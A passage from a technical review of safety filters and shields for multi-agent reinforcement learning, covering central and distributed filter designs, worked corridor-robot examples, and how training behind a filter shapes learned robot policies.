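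The final option is for every agent to follow the backup policy. If the current state is recoverable, this option always passes, because one step of the backup policy leads to another recoverable state.

The algorithm executes only joint actions that pass the check, so a team that starts in a recoverable state stays in recoverable states, which are all collision-free. This argument resembles the proof of recursive feasibility, but uses the braking manoeuvre instead of the shifted plan.

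The search can brake more agents than necessary. For example, when the two corridor robots are 5.5 m apart, approach each other at 1.5 m/s and both propose full acceleration, one could safely accelerate if the other braked fully. But they would collide in the first check, so both fail it and have to brake. Trying every combination would have found the option where only one brakes, and the smallest joint correction would let both accelerate at 0.41 m/s².

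### What the shield cost in the experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation across 500 episodes, with three or four robots and three or four obstacles. Each robot had to reach its own goal in a square arena 2 units wide. Robots and obstacles had a radius of 0.1. The policies were trained with MADDPG, a standard method with a central critic, using a reward that penalized collisions. The shield was added after training, so the experiment does not show how it affects learning.

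With four robots and four obstacles, the learned policies alone kept the robots safe less than half the time. Both shields, the one that brakes every robot and the selective one, kept every robot safe in every episode. The proof predicts this, because the shield's model was exact and the motion was deterministic. The result therefore gives no evidence about real robots, whose brakes and sensors are imperfect.

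In many cases, robots reached their goals about ten times as often with the selective shield as with the shield that brakes everyone. Teams of three reached their goals almost as often with the selective shield as without a shield, even though the unshielded count included robots that had collided on the way. Teams of four reached them much less often with the selective shield than without a shield.

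Zhang and colleagues think the fourth robot caused many more encounters between robots, and therefore more braking. Adding it doubled the number of pairs from three to six. The choice of backup policy probably matters as well. At top speed, a robot in this experiment needed 4.5 units to stop, more than twice the width of the arena. A shield that relies on braking has to keep such robots slow whenever anything is ahead of them, even if they could steer around it.

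### Later work on shielding

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses this last weakness for single agents. Its method searches for the route back to safety that earns the most reward, according to *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025). The 2025 paper also describes a robust version of shielding for random dynamics, which uses sampled outcomes to establish a probability of recovery.

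Some work on teams has moved away from the central computer. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) uses a method that commits an agent to a path only after checking that the path ends in a safe backup manoeuvre. In a formation-flight test, this was the only one of the compared methods that avoided all safety violations, but the paper leaves collision constraints between agents in a distributed network to future work. *R3R* (2025) extends the method to such networks by having each agent check its new path against the paths its neighbours have already committed to.

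*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos, September 2026) divides up to 100 simulated warehouse robots into four groups and gives each group its own central filter. Each robot can move one cell on a grid or wait. The filter first checks the group's proposed joint action, then versions with one robot's action changed, then versions with two changed, and executes the first safe one. If it finds none within 500 candidates, the whole group waits. The filter treats every cell that another group's robots could reach in the next step as occupied.

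Sun and colleagues tested teams of 40 to 100 robots with a fifth of the messages between groups lost. They saw no collisions in 100 episodes per team size, and the filters changed fewer than 8% of the robots' actions. The limit of 500 candidates can cut the search short, since a group of 25 robots has 4,901 candidates that change at most two robots' actions. But on average the filters examined no more than about 36.

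These filters check only one step ahead. That is enough on this grid if they have the positions of all the robots, because a robot can always stop instantly and wait.

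## Filters split among the agents

If a central filter's computer or radio link fails, the whole team loses its protection. Each agent can instead run its own filter and correct only its own action. Whether these local filters protect the team depends on what each agent assumes about the others.

### What each robot assumes about the other

Take the corridor robots again, 5.5 m apart and approaching each other at 1.5 m/s each. Both policies propose +1 m/s² for the next half second. The pair can still stop in time afterwards if

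(a₁ + 3.5)² + (a₂ + 3.5)² ≤ 30.5

Robot 1 controls only a₁, so its filter has to put in some value for a₂.

Suppose robot 1's filter assumes that robot 2 will brake fully, so a₂ = −1. The second term is then 2.5² = 6.25, which leaves (a₁ + 3.5)² ≤ 24.25, or a₁ ≤ 1.42, so the filter approves the proposed +1. Robot 2's filter assumes the same of robot 1 and also approves +1. Half a second later, the robots are 3.75 m apart and moving at 2 m/s each. Even if both then brake fully, they collide while each is moving at 0.5 m/s.

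Now suppose each robot assumes that the other will accelerate fully for this step and brake afterwards. With a₂ = +1, the second term is 4.5² = 20.25. That leaves (a₁ + 3.5)² ≤ 10.25, so a₁ ≤ √10.25 − 3.5 ≈ −0.30, and both robots have to brake at 0.30 m/s². This is safe but more cautious than necessary. If they then brake fully, they stop 2.25 m apart instead of 1 m. The joint filter would have let both accelerate at 0.41 m/s².

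The difference of 0.71 m/s² per robot is the price of not knowing the other robot's next action. A message could supply that knowledge, but so could a rule agreed in advance. The robots have 4.5 m to use up between them, so they could agree that each may use half. By the earlier formula for stopping distance, robot i then needs

[(aᵢ + 3.5)² + 2.75] / 8 ≤ 2.25

which gives aᵢ ≤ 0.41, the same as the joint filter. Each robot needs to know only the current gap and both speeds.

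The fixed split is more conservative when the proposals differ. If robot 1 proposes +1 and robot 2 proposes −1, the left-hand side of the joint condition is 26.5, so a joint filter passes both unchanged. The split still limits robot 1 to 0.41, although robot 2 leaves most of its half unused. To use the rest, the robots have to share their intended actions.

On a graph with axes a₁ and a₂, the safe joint actions fill part of a disc, and separate limits on a₁ and a₂ form a rectangle. Local filters guarantee the team's safety if the whole rectangle lies inside the safe region, because the robots may take any combination of approved actions. If each robot assumes the other will brake, the rectangle's corner at (1, 1) lies outside the disc. The equal split moves this corner to (0.41, 0.41), which is on the disc's edge.

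*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same restriction for shields with finite sets of actions. An earlier method turns a central shield into a list of permitted actions for each agent, and adds an action to a list only if every resulting combination is safe. At the doorway that fits one robot, every joint action is safe except "both go". In any given state, one robot's list must therefore contain only "wait", even if the other robot also waits. In the 2026 paper, agents instead learn to choose among contracts that the designer has certified in advance. At the doorway, one contract might let robot 1 go first, and another might let robot 2 go first.

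### When the worst case leaves no action

Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025) combine a worst-case assumption with a split margin in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*. Their agents share their states but not their actions. Each agent first looks for the action closest to its proposal that keeps the team safe whatever the others do in this step. The team is safe if even one agent finds and takes such an action. In the corridor, robot 1 can keep the team safe by braking at 0.30 m/s², even if robot 2 accelerates fully.

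Often no such action exists. After both corridor robots have braked at 0.30 m/s² for half a second, they are 4.07 m apart and moving at 1.35 m/s. This state is not dangerous, because they could still stop 2.25 m apart. But if robot 1 assumes that robot 2 will accelerate for another half second, then even with robot 1 braking fully, the two need 3.43 m to stop and have only 3.07 m, so the worst-case filter finds no safe action after a single step.

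Lederer and colleagues' filter then falls back on a known safe policy. It calculates how much margin that policy leaves, divides the margin equally among the agents, and lets each agent depart from the safe policy as far as its share allows. In the corridor, full braking leaves 1.25 m to spare, or about 0.62 m per robot. With an exact calculation, each robot would need to brake at only 0.06 m/s². The published rule is usually stricter because it uses a general bound on how much a change of action can reduce the margin.

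This fallback protects the team only if every agent follows it, but the agents don't have to coordinate the switch. If any agent still has a worst-case action, that action protects everyone. If no agent has one, they all fall back at the same step.

Because the model is uncertain, the filter guarantees only a minimum probability of staying safe for K steps, which depends on an extra safety margin ε required at each step. Lederer and colleagues set ε to 0 in their experiments. This makes the guaranteed minimum zero beyond one step, so the evidence for safety over longer periods comes only from the simulations. With two agents pulling a mass by springs, the distributed filter performed much like a central one. When two to four agents had to avoid each other, violations became more frequent as the team grew. Lederer and colleagues say the method suits only small teams, because every agent must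 know the full state and the worst-case search quickly becomes more complex.

### Neighbours who trade room

Muntwiler, Wabersich and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control*, let neighbours renegotiate their shares at every step. They extend the predictive safety filter to networks of linear subsystems that affect each other's motion, such as masses joined by springs. Agent i's state changes according to

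sᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t) + Bᵢ aᵢ(t) + Gᵢ wᵢ(t)

where wᵢ is a bounded disturbance. Agent j is a neighbour of agent i if Aᵢⱼ is not zero, and neighbours can exchange messages.

As in a central robust filter, the team follows a plan, and feedback keeps the true state inside a tube around it. Here each agent's feedback uses only its own deviation from the plan and those of its neighbours. The tube is a single ellipsoid for the whole network of M agents:

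q₁(e) + q₂(e) + … + q_M(e) ≤ 1

The term qᵢ(e) is a weighted square of the deviations of agent i and its neighbours. Each agent receives a share βᵢ and must keep qᵢ(e) ≤ βᵢ. If the shares add up to at most 1, the team is inside the tube, although no agent checks the whole sum.

A larger share helps an agent follow its policy because the agent is allowed to start its plan further from its actual state. The feedback term can then vary more, which gives the agent more ways to produce the action its policy proposed.

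Agents therefore trade. At each step agent i changes its share by Δβᵢ, and the changes must cancel out over the network. Checking that directly would take a sum over all the agents. Muntwiler and colleagues replace it with one condition per agent, which involves only that agent's neighbours j:

Σⱼ Δβⱼ / dⱼ = 0

Here dⱼ is the number of agent j's neighbours. In the sum of these conditions over the whole network, each Δβⱼ appears dⱼ times, once for each of agent j's neighbours, and is divided by dⱼ each time. It therefore counts once in the total, so the changes sum to zero.

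The local conditions are stricter than the global one, and how much stricter depends on the shape of the network. In a ring of five agents, each agent's two neighbours must make equal and opposite changes. Agents 1 and 3 are both neighbours of agent 2, so Δβ₃ = −Δβ₁. Continuing round the ring in steps of two leads from 1 to 3, 5, 2, 4 and back to 1, and the sign flips at each of the five steps. This gives Δβ₁ = −Δβ₁, so Δβ₁ must be zero. The same holds for every other agent, so no trade is possible. A ring allows trades only if its number of agents is a multiple of four.

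In a star network of five agents, one agent is in the centre and the other four are connected only to it. Each outer agent's condition therefore fixes the centre's share. The centre's own condition requires only that the four outer agents' changes add up to zero, so the outer agents can trade freely with one another, and one of them can take the room it needs for an unusual move from the other three.

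### Why the network always has a next plan

The filter solves the same kind of problem as a central robust filter, but it divides the terminal set by agent so that neighbours can handle it among themselves. Agent i's planned final state must lie in an ellipsoid of size αᵢ, which changes from step to step according to the neighbours' states. One agent's ellipsoid can grow while another's shrinks, because only the total size has to stay bounded.

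The feasibility proof again uses the shifted plan, but it also needs valid shares. At the next step, each βᵢ takes the value of qᵢ at the new deviation. These values add up to at most 1 because the feedback keeps the team inside the tube. The shifted plan is then valid without trading, meaning every Δβᵢ is zero.

A network that cannot trade, such as the ring of five, is therefore just as safe as one that can, but it follows the policies' proposals less closely.

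The agents still have to solve one coupled problem at every step. They use a distributed algorithm, in which each agent works on its own part and exchanges results with its neighbours until the results agree.

### The chain of nine masses

Muntwiler and colleagues simulated the filter on a row of nine masses joined by springs and dampers. Each mass had to stay within 1 m of its reference position, except that the second could move only 0.1 m in one direction. An earlier method for designing tubes found none that fitted these limits, but their method, which chooses the feedback and the shape of the tube together, found one.

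The proposals came from a linear feedback law that did not account for the limits. Without the filter, mass 2 slowed too late and crossed its limit. With the filter, it stopped in time, while mass 8, which was not at risk of crossing its limit, moved exactly as its controller proposed.

In a further test with 20 sets of starting positions, the filtered linear controller had a lower objective value (the sum of squared positions, speeds and inputs) than a robust distributed predictive controller that did the whole task itself. Its median solver time was also 35% lower. A second filtered controller, a predictive controller without robust margins, also had a lower objective value but saved only about 7% of the solver time. The times come from one computer, so they exclude the time a real network would need to send messages.

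The experiment used no reinforcement learning, so it shows only that the filter can protect a network from an unsafe controller. It is also weak evidence that trading helps. The first mass in the chain has mass 2 as its only neighbour, so its condition forces Δβ₂ to be zero. The condition for mass 3 then forces Δβ₄ to be zero, and so on along the chain. Only the odd-numbered masses can trade, in the fixed proportions 1, −2, 2, −2, 1. Mass 2, which had the tightest limit, could not gain any room from its neighbours.

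### Computing the safe set in advance

Carron, Sieber and Zeilinger (2020), in *Distributed Safe Learning using an Invariance-based Safety Framework*, do most of the computation before the agents start to move. They divide the state space into regions and, for each region, compute an ellipsoidal safe set that reaches into it and a linear backup controller that keeps the network inside that ellipsoid. The union of the ellipsoids covers more states than any single one could.

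During operation the agents predict one step ahead. An ellipsoid for N agents has the form

s₁ᵀP₁s₁ + … + s_NᵀP_Ns_N ≤ 1

so each agent can compute its own term, and the agents find the average by repeatedly exchanging values with their neighbours. The state is in the ellipsoid if the average is at most 1/N. With three agents whose terms are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.3 and the state is safe, even though the first agent uses well over a third of the total.

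If the predicted state lies outside every ellipsoid, all the agents switch to the backup controller closest to what they proposed. One reckless agent can therefore trigger the backup controller for the whole network, much as a shield that treats a team as one large robot brakes everyone. Carron and colleagues note that Muntwiler and colleagues' filter is especially useful when the best operating point is close to a limit, but takes more computation.

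Unlike Muntwiler and colleagues, they used reinforcement learning. Three simulated agents trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, never broke a limit with the filter on, and learned in about as many iterations as without it. The ellipsoids allowed for errors of 20% in the model's parameters, but the simulator used the values at the centre of that range, so the filter was not tested with parameter errors. In another simulation, the filter kept a chain of 25 agents within their limits when an exploration algorithm would otherwise have pushed some of them towards or past those limits.

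### Letting one agent get worse so that the team recovers

Both filters assume that the network starts in a safe state. A car that joins a platoon while driving too fast can break that assumption. *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues, 2026) extends the recovery method of Wabersich and Zeilinger to networks.

Suppose the middle car of three is 0.3 m too close to the car ahead, and the car behind it is exactly at the minimum distance. If the middle car brakes, both gaps might soon be 0.1 m too small. A rule that no car's violation may grow would forbid the braking. Ohnemus and colleagues let an individual violation grow as long as the total over the network falls, here from 0.3 to 0.2 m. They prove that the network returns to a safe set if it starts close enough to one and the model is exact.

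As with soft constraints in a central filter, the agents solve two problems at each step, first finding the smallest total violation and then the smallest corrections. In simulated platoons of up to 40 cars, the distances between cars recovered even when the first cars started out touching and all the cars kept trying to accelerate. The distributed algorithm needed an average of 15 rounds for the first problem. With a step of 0.1 s, that would leave less than 7 ms per round for computing and messages, even without counting the second problem. The estimated computing time hardly grew with the number of cars, but the estimate assumes that all the agents compute in parallel and that messages take no time.

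Ohnemus and colleagues also ran the filter on four miniature race cars. When a car approached the platoon at high speed, limited braking made brief constraint violations unavoidable, but the platoon then recovered. Ohnemus and colleagues say that Muntwiler and colleagues' filter would have had no solution in this case. Because there were so few cars, they solved the optimization problems centrally, so the distributed algorithm has not yet run on hardware. Hand-designed controllers proposed the actions.

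The method covers agents coupled through their dynamics, but robots in a team move independently and are coupled by the distance rule instead. A platoon of cars avoids this difficulty because each car's state can include the gap to the car ahead, so the distance rule becomes a limit on that car's own state. This works as long as the order of the cars is known, but robots on an open floor have no such order, since any robot may meet any other.

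*Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a method in which neighbouring agents adjust their actions to keep each other safe, including in networks with coupled dynamics. The method requires messages between agents up to two links apart. It also assumes that each agent's problem always has a solution, whereas the predictive filters are designed so that this can be proved.

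### One broadcast, or none

The equal split worked in the corridor because the total distance the robots use up is the sum of what each one uses. This is not true on open ground. Suppose two robots side by side, 1.2 m apart, each drive 0.8 m forward and 0.2 m towards the other. If each assumes the other stands still, it predicts that the distance between them will grow to 1.28 m, but they end up 0.8 m apart. The error vanishes as the time step shrinks, but a real controller has a finite step.

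Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, point out this flaw in an earlier split and derive a split that avoids it for rectangular vehicles that turn as they drive. Each vehicle broadcasts its state and route once per step. Every vehicle can then predict how all of them would brake to a stop along their routes, and it corrects its own action so that this joint braking stays free of collisions. The guarantee assumes that the vehicles move exactly as the model predicts and that messages arrive reliably and without delay.

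In simulations of a roundabout and an intersection, the filter prevented every collision that unsafe multi-agent policies would have caused. Xu and colleagues also compared their filtered policies with recordings of 1,264 human drivers at a roundabout. The policies cut the median travel time by 14% without a collision.

The agents in *Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance* (Studt and Schildbach, 2026) don't exchange messages, and neither do Dawood and colleagues' robots. Studt and Schildbach give each agent a circular region large enough for it to accelerate for one step and then stop. The regions don't overlap, so an agent that can stop inside its own region doesn't endanger the others, and an agent caught between two others needs no special treatment.

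The regions have to move with the agents. After each step, every agent calculates a new region for itself and all the others from their observed states. If none of the new regions overlap, all the agents adopt theirs. Otherwise, only agents whose new regions touch no other agent's old or new region adopt them, and the rest keep their old ones. All the agents apply the same rule to the same observations, so they agree on the result without communicating. A further constraint ensures that an agent's old stopping plan always fits inside its new region.

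The circles take up a lot of space because they also cover directions in which the agent is not moving. At 1.5 m/s, the corridor robots would need to be about 6.8 m apart to keep their circles from overlapping, whereas a central filter can start from any gap of at least 3.25 m. Every agent also has to observe all the others exactly, at the same instants, and know their stopping behaviour. Agents following the rule can still deadlock.

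Studt and Schildbach use this method to steer agents to their targets, not to correct a learned policy. But the safety proof concerns the stopping plan and allows other objectives, so a version that stays close to a policy's proposed actions should keep the guarantee. Speed is a bigger obstacle, because with 20 agents solving each problem took 162 ms on average, longer than the 100 ms time step, although Studt and Schildbach had not optimised the program.

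In *Local Safety Filters for Networked Systems via Two-Time-Scale Design*, Dall'Anese (2026) proposes a filter that does not require agents to observe one another. Each agent measures how fast its own state is changing and subtracts the effect of its own correction. The remainder includes the influence of the rest of the network. The filter reacts to this influence instead of predicting it, and it does not in general guarantee safety. Dall'Anese proves a bound on how far the network can deviate from the trajectory an ideal filter would produce. In a simulated power grid with 14 nodes, a sufficiently fast filter kept the frequency above its limit. Each limit concerns a single agent's state, so the method does not apply directly to collisions.

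The table compares what each design requires while it is running:

| Design | Communication | Model | Computation at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muntwiler and colleagues | Repeated messages between neighbours | Linear, bounded disturbances | One shared problem over the horizon |
| Carron and colleagues | Neighbours' states and a network average | Linear, parameters within a known range | Evaluating stored functions |
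| Lederer and colleagues | All agents' states | A probability distribution over models | Worst-case search by each agent |
| Ohnemus and colleagues | Repeated messages between neighbours | Exact; terminal sets worked out for linear systems | Two shared problems over the horizon |
| Xu and colleagues | One broadcast of states and routes | Exact vehicle model and road map | Small quadratic programs and a final check |
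| Studt and Schildbach | None, but each agent observes all the others | Exact, may be nonlinear | One nonlinear problem per agent |
| Dall'Anese | None | Only the effect of the agent's own input | A formula |

The designs of Xu and colleagues and of Studt and Schildbach are the best fit for robots that meet on open ground, because both handle collisions between agents that move independently. Both also require the robots to stop in an agreed way. If a robot fails to do so because its brakes are weak or its clock is late, the safety guarantee no longer holds for that robot or its neighbours.

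## What agents learn when their actions are corrected

When a filter runs during training, the reward comes from the executed action, which may differ from the one the policy proposed. The learning algorithm has to relate the two actions, and how it does so affects what the agents propose later, how often the filter corrects them, and whether they would be safe without it.

### The choices in training

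A designer first decides whether to treat the filter as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy, two options that *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares. If the filter is part of the environment, the policy proposes an action and observes the result, and the learning algorithm needs no changes. If the filter is the policy's last layer, the policy's output is the executed action. The algorithm then calculates how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed action, and uses that derivative to adjust the network.

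The next choice is which action to store. Learning algorithms record each step as a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and the recorded action can be the proposed one or the executed one. The designer can also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes, usually in proportion to the squared correction:

r − w‖â − a‖²

Here â is the proposed action, a is the executed action and w is a weight. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares four ways to train an agent: on the proposed action, on the proposed action with a penalty, on the executed action, and on both actions.

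### Many proposals, one outcome

When the two corridor robots that start 5.5 m apart both propose 1 m/s², the joint filter returns the closest point on the disc of safe joint actions, about (0.41, 0.41). If both propose 0.6 m/s², it returns the same point, because (1, 1) and (0.6, 0.6) lie on the same line from the centre of the disc. The robots make the same move and receive the same reward in both cases. This effect, called action aliasing, prevents the learner from using the reward to distinguish the two proposals, even though 0.6 was closer to being safe.

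Treating the filter as part of the environment harms learning when the best action lies inside the safe region. Suppose the team would do best at (0.2, 0.2), perhaps because gentler acceleration avoids hard braking later, but the policies currently propose (1, 1). An accurate critic then gives the same value to every proposal on the line from (0.41, 0.41) to (1, 1), so its gradient doesn't move the policies along that line toward the better action. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic. An inaccurate critic may still have some slope along the line, which can help.

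If the filter is part of the policy, the critic only has to evaluate executed actions, and it can correctly learn that the value rises as these move from (0.41, 0.41) towards (0.2, 0.2). But this information is lost in the filter's derivative. If robot 1 alone lowers its proposal from 1 to 0.9, the filter returns about (0.36, 0.45). If both robots lower their proposals to 0.9, it still returns (0.41, 0.41), so the derivative for a joint reduction is zero, however accurate the critic is.

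Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. They also prove that the two arrangements give identical updates for algorithms that sample actions from a probability distribution and use a critic that values only states. These algorithms estimate how good an action was from the rewards and states that followed, which are the same in both arrangements.

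### When a teammate causes the correction

With a joint filter, the correction to one agent's action can depend on what its teammates propose, a difficulty that a single agent never faces. Suppose robot 1 proposes 0.4 m/s² and robot 2 proposes 1 m/s². The filter returns about (0.12, 0.67) m/s², which cuts robot 1's proposal by 0.28 m/s². If robot 2 had also proposed 0.4 m/s², robot 1's proposal would have passed unchanged.

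For robot 1, the same proposal in the same state leads to 0.4 one time and 0.12 another. This adds to the non-stationarity already present in multi-agent learning, because the correction changes whenever the teammate's policy does. A central critic that takes the joint proposal as input can account for this, unlike one that receives only robot 1's action.

Under the joint filter, a robot can also gain by proposing excessive acceleration. If robot 1 raises its proposal from 0.4 to 1 while robot 2 stays at 1, robot 1's executed acceleration rises from 0.12 to 0.41 and robot 2's falls from 0.67 to 0.41. Robots that are each rewarded for their own speed would therefore learn to propose the maximum. A reward for the team's total progress largely removes this incentive, because the sum of the two accelerations hardly changes.

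A penalty has to be divided among the agents too. If w = 1 and each robot is penalized for its own correction, robot 1 is penalized 0.08 for a proposal that was unsafe only in combination. If each robot is instead penalized for the team's total correction, the penalty is 0.19 each, and every robot has to work out whose proposal caused it. The equal split agreed in advance avoids this problem, since robot 1's 0.4 is always within its own limit of 0.41.

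### Which action to store

Storing the proposed action keeps the data consistent with the policy that produced it. This matters most for on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's choices. Suppose a policy proposes accelerations from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and the filter executes 0.41. If the algorithm records 0.41, it treats an action almost six standard deviations from the mean as the policy's choice. The gradient that shifts the mean is proportional to (a − mean)/variance. This ratio is −59 here, compared with ±10 for a typical sample, so a few corrected steps could dominate the update.

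Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that another controller chose, so they can store the executed action. The critic then learns correct values for safe actions but has no data on unsafe ones and may overestimate their value.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested the four options on a simulated drone that moved in a vertical plane, with five algorithms and ten training runs each. Storing proposed actions with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and even a constant penalty helped. Storing executed actions improved learning when the closest safe action replaced the proposed one, but made it worse when the replacement was a random safe action, which is usually much further from the proposed one. The paper recommends storing executed actions only for off-policy methods. It also warns that in other tasks the penalty may need careful tuning or may fail,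 because agents can find unintended ways to avoid it.

### What the penalty repairs

Penalizing the squared correction gives the critic a slope where it was flat. The squared corrections add up to 0.71 for the proposal (1, 1) and 0.08 for (0.6, 0.6), so the critic can now assign the two proposals different values.

When the filter is part of the policy, a reward penalty doesn't repair the zero derivative. The usual remedy adds the squared correction directly to the policy's loss. This moves the corridor proposals from (1, 1) towards (0.41, 0.41), but has no effect inside the safe region. The added term also doesn't account for how the current action affects later corrections. For example, after the robots execute (0.41, 0.41), only full braking is safe, so if they propose (1, 1) again, the squared corrections at the next step add up to 8.

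Markgraf and colleagues train a second critic to predict the total future penalty. This critic takes the proposed action as input, so its gradient doesn't pass through the filter and can push proposals into the interior of the safe region.

They compared these remedies on four simulated single-agent tasks, with seven training runs for each setting. The table shows mean returns for TD3, an off-policy algorithm whose policy outputs one definite action. Values closer to zero are better, and each remedy appears with the best of four weights:

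| Task | Environment, no penalty | Environment, penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, direct term | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Making the filter part of the policy without a remedy was clearly worse than treating it as part of the environment in three of the four tasks, as the theory suggests. Adding a remedy made the policy version match or beat the environment version, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

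The reward penalty is less dependable than it appeared in the earlier drone tests. With TD3, it lowered the return on the pendulum and energy tasks at every weight tested. In the energy task, a weight of 0.5 cut interventions from about 17 per episode to 0.4, but the return fell from −16 to −20. An agent can need fewer interventions because it has become too cautious.

The penalty also did badly in navigation, where the shortest safe route runs close to obstacles. With A2C, an on-policy algorithm, the largest weight reduced the return from −19 to −56, and the filter intervened more often than it did without a penalty. On the pendulum, by contrast, a weight of 0.5 improved A2C's return from −177 to −25. Choosing the best of four weights after the test also makes every remedy look slightly better than it is.

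A designer can leave out the penalty. *FAITH* (2026) trains a task policy through a learned filter with no safety term in its reward, so that safety does not compete with the task. Oh and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way can still reach the best safe return with an ideal least-restrictive filter.

### Training behind a predictive filter

Markgraf and colleagues tested filters that compute the safe actions for one step from a set worked out in advance. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, used a true predictive safety filter with a 20-step horizon. A simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight slightly larger than the permitted area, so the policy had to learn how to behave at the limits.

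They made three changes to ordinary training and tested every combination:

- Filtering the training actions cut constraint violations to nearly zero.
- Penalising corrections reduced violations and made the drone's control inputs smoother.
- Safe resets, which discard any starting state from which the filter finds no plan, made learning faster and raised the final return.

All three together gave the best return and the fewest violations. The algorithm was PPO, which is on-policy, so they stored the proposed actions.

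In a second experiment they varied the penalty. The rows marked "filtered" use all three changes and penalise corrections. The "ordinary" rows have none of the changes, and their penalty applies to actual violations. The maximum return is 250:

| Training | Penalty weight | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 200 | 222 | 83% |
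| Ordinary | 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 67% |
| Filtered | 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.2% |
| Filtered | 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.2% |
| Filtered | 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.2% |
| Filtered | 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.2% |

The remaining 0.2% of violations arose because the filter's constraints were soft. The two kinds of training differ mainly in safety. When both flew with the filter, the best filtered policy's return was only 2% higher than the best ordinary policy's. Returns varied by about 14 within each group, so that gain is weak evidence of better performance.

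The "without filter" column shows how much a policy can come to depend on its filter. Policies trained with a small penalty were almost useless without the filter. A penalty weight of 10 preserved the average return, though returns varied widely, and every policy still violated constraints without the filter. A good return therefore doesn't show that a policy has learned to be safe.

Filtered training reached a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps, but each step took about five times as long to compute, so training in simulation took roughly twice as long. On a real drone, each step lasts 20 ms, and the filtered learner needed only 12 to 15 ms of computation per step. The extra computation would therefore not slow training, and the drone would need fewer flights.

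Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew policies trained in simulation on a real drone, with the filter on. Out of a maximum return of 375, policies trained without the filter scored 264 with no penalty for violating constraints and 312 with one, while the best policy trained with the filter scored 316. The penalty alone therefore gave most of the improvement, but policies trained that way broke constraints on 14% of their training steps, compared with 6% for the best policy trained with the filter. That 6% was higher than in the first simulation partly because this training added random disturbances.

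### Adding or removing the filter after training

A policy trained without a filter can work poorly with a filter added later. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a game between two simulated four-legged robots, each trying to cross the other's line without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. The filter is learned and the robots are opponents, so the results apply only indirectly to teams with predictive filters.

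Robots that trained and played with the same filter won 76.5% of their games and avoided violations in 90%. Wu and colleagues also added this filter to four kinds of policy trained without it. The share of games without a violation rose by up to 22 percentage points, but win rates changed by at most about 7 points and stayed well below 76.5%. The added filter intervened often because the policies kept outputting unsafe actions.

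In a second version, with one attacker and one defender, the added filter hurt performance more. Win rates fell for three of the four kinds of policy, in one case from 68% to 46%.

Removing a filter is riskier than adding one because it also reduces safety. Dawood and colleagues' wheeled robots began to collide when their filters were switched off. Gadipudi and colleagues found a more extreme case when they trained three simulated agents with soft actor-critic, a widely used off-policy algorithm, and treated the agents' joint filter as part of the environment. The agents never collided during training. Without the filter, they reached their goals but collided in 98% of episodes.

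Action aliasing explains much of this. The critic learned that driving straight at a teammate is harmless, which was true as long as the filter changed the action. The training data also contained no collisions and few near-collisions, so the agents had never had to get out of such situations without the filter's help.

### Copying the filter into the policies

Gadipudi and colleagues designed a method to train agents that will run without a filter. During training, a central filter based on control barrier functions corrects the joint action. The method then deals with the two causes of failure separately.

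To avoid overvaluing unsafe proposals, an agent can learn only from executed actions, using an algorithm called implicit Q-learning. Many off-policy algorithms use the critic to estimate the value of the policy's next action, even if no agent has ever executed that action. Implicit Q-learning instead estimates the value of a state from the better actions recorded there. The policy then learns to imitate executed actions, with more weight on those that turned out better than expected.

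The method generates artificial examples of the missing situations, with agents placed within 0.6 m of an obstacle, a wall or each other and pointed towards it. A simple controller proposes a move towards the goal, the filter corrects it, and the policy learns to copy the corrected action, a step called distillation. No agent has to enter these states, so the training stays free of collisions.

The finished policies use only what each agent senses nearby, but the joint filter's correction depends on what the neighbour proposed, which the agent can't sense. Suppose a neighbour is equally likely to propose stopping or approaching at 1 m/s. The filter's corrections for the agent differ by 0.5 m/s between the two cases, so the agent's best single guess is 0.25 m/s off either way. Gadipudi and colleagues prove that no local policy can avoid this error. They also prove that agents that set their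 speed directly can stay safe without copying the filter exactly. It is enough for each agent to meet its own half of the condition for each pair, as with the equal split in the corridor, within a small tolerance.

Ablation tests, which remove one part of the method at a time, show which parts matter. All the policies below trained with three agents and ran without a filter, and the agents controlled their acceleration:

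| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 agents | Episodes with a collision, 16 agents | Goals reached, 3 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 2.0% | 93.2% |
| Soft actor-critic and distillation | 0% | 13.0% | 95.4% |
| Implicit Q-learning and distillation | 0% | 7.0% | 93.4% |

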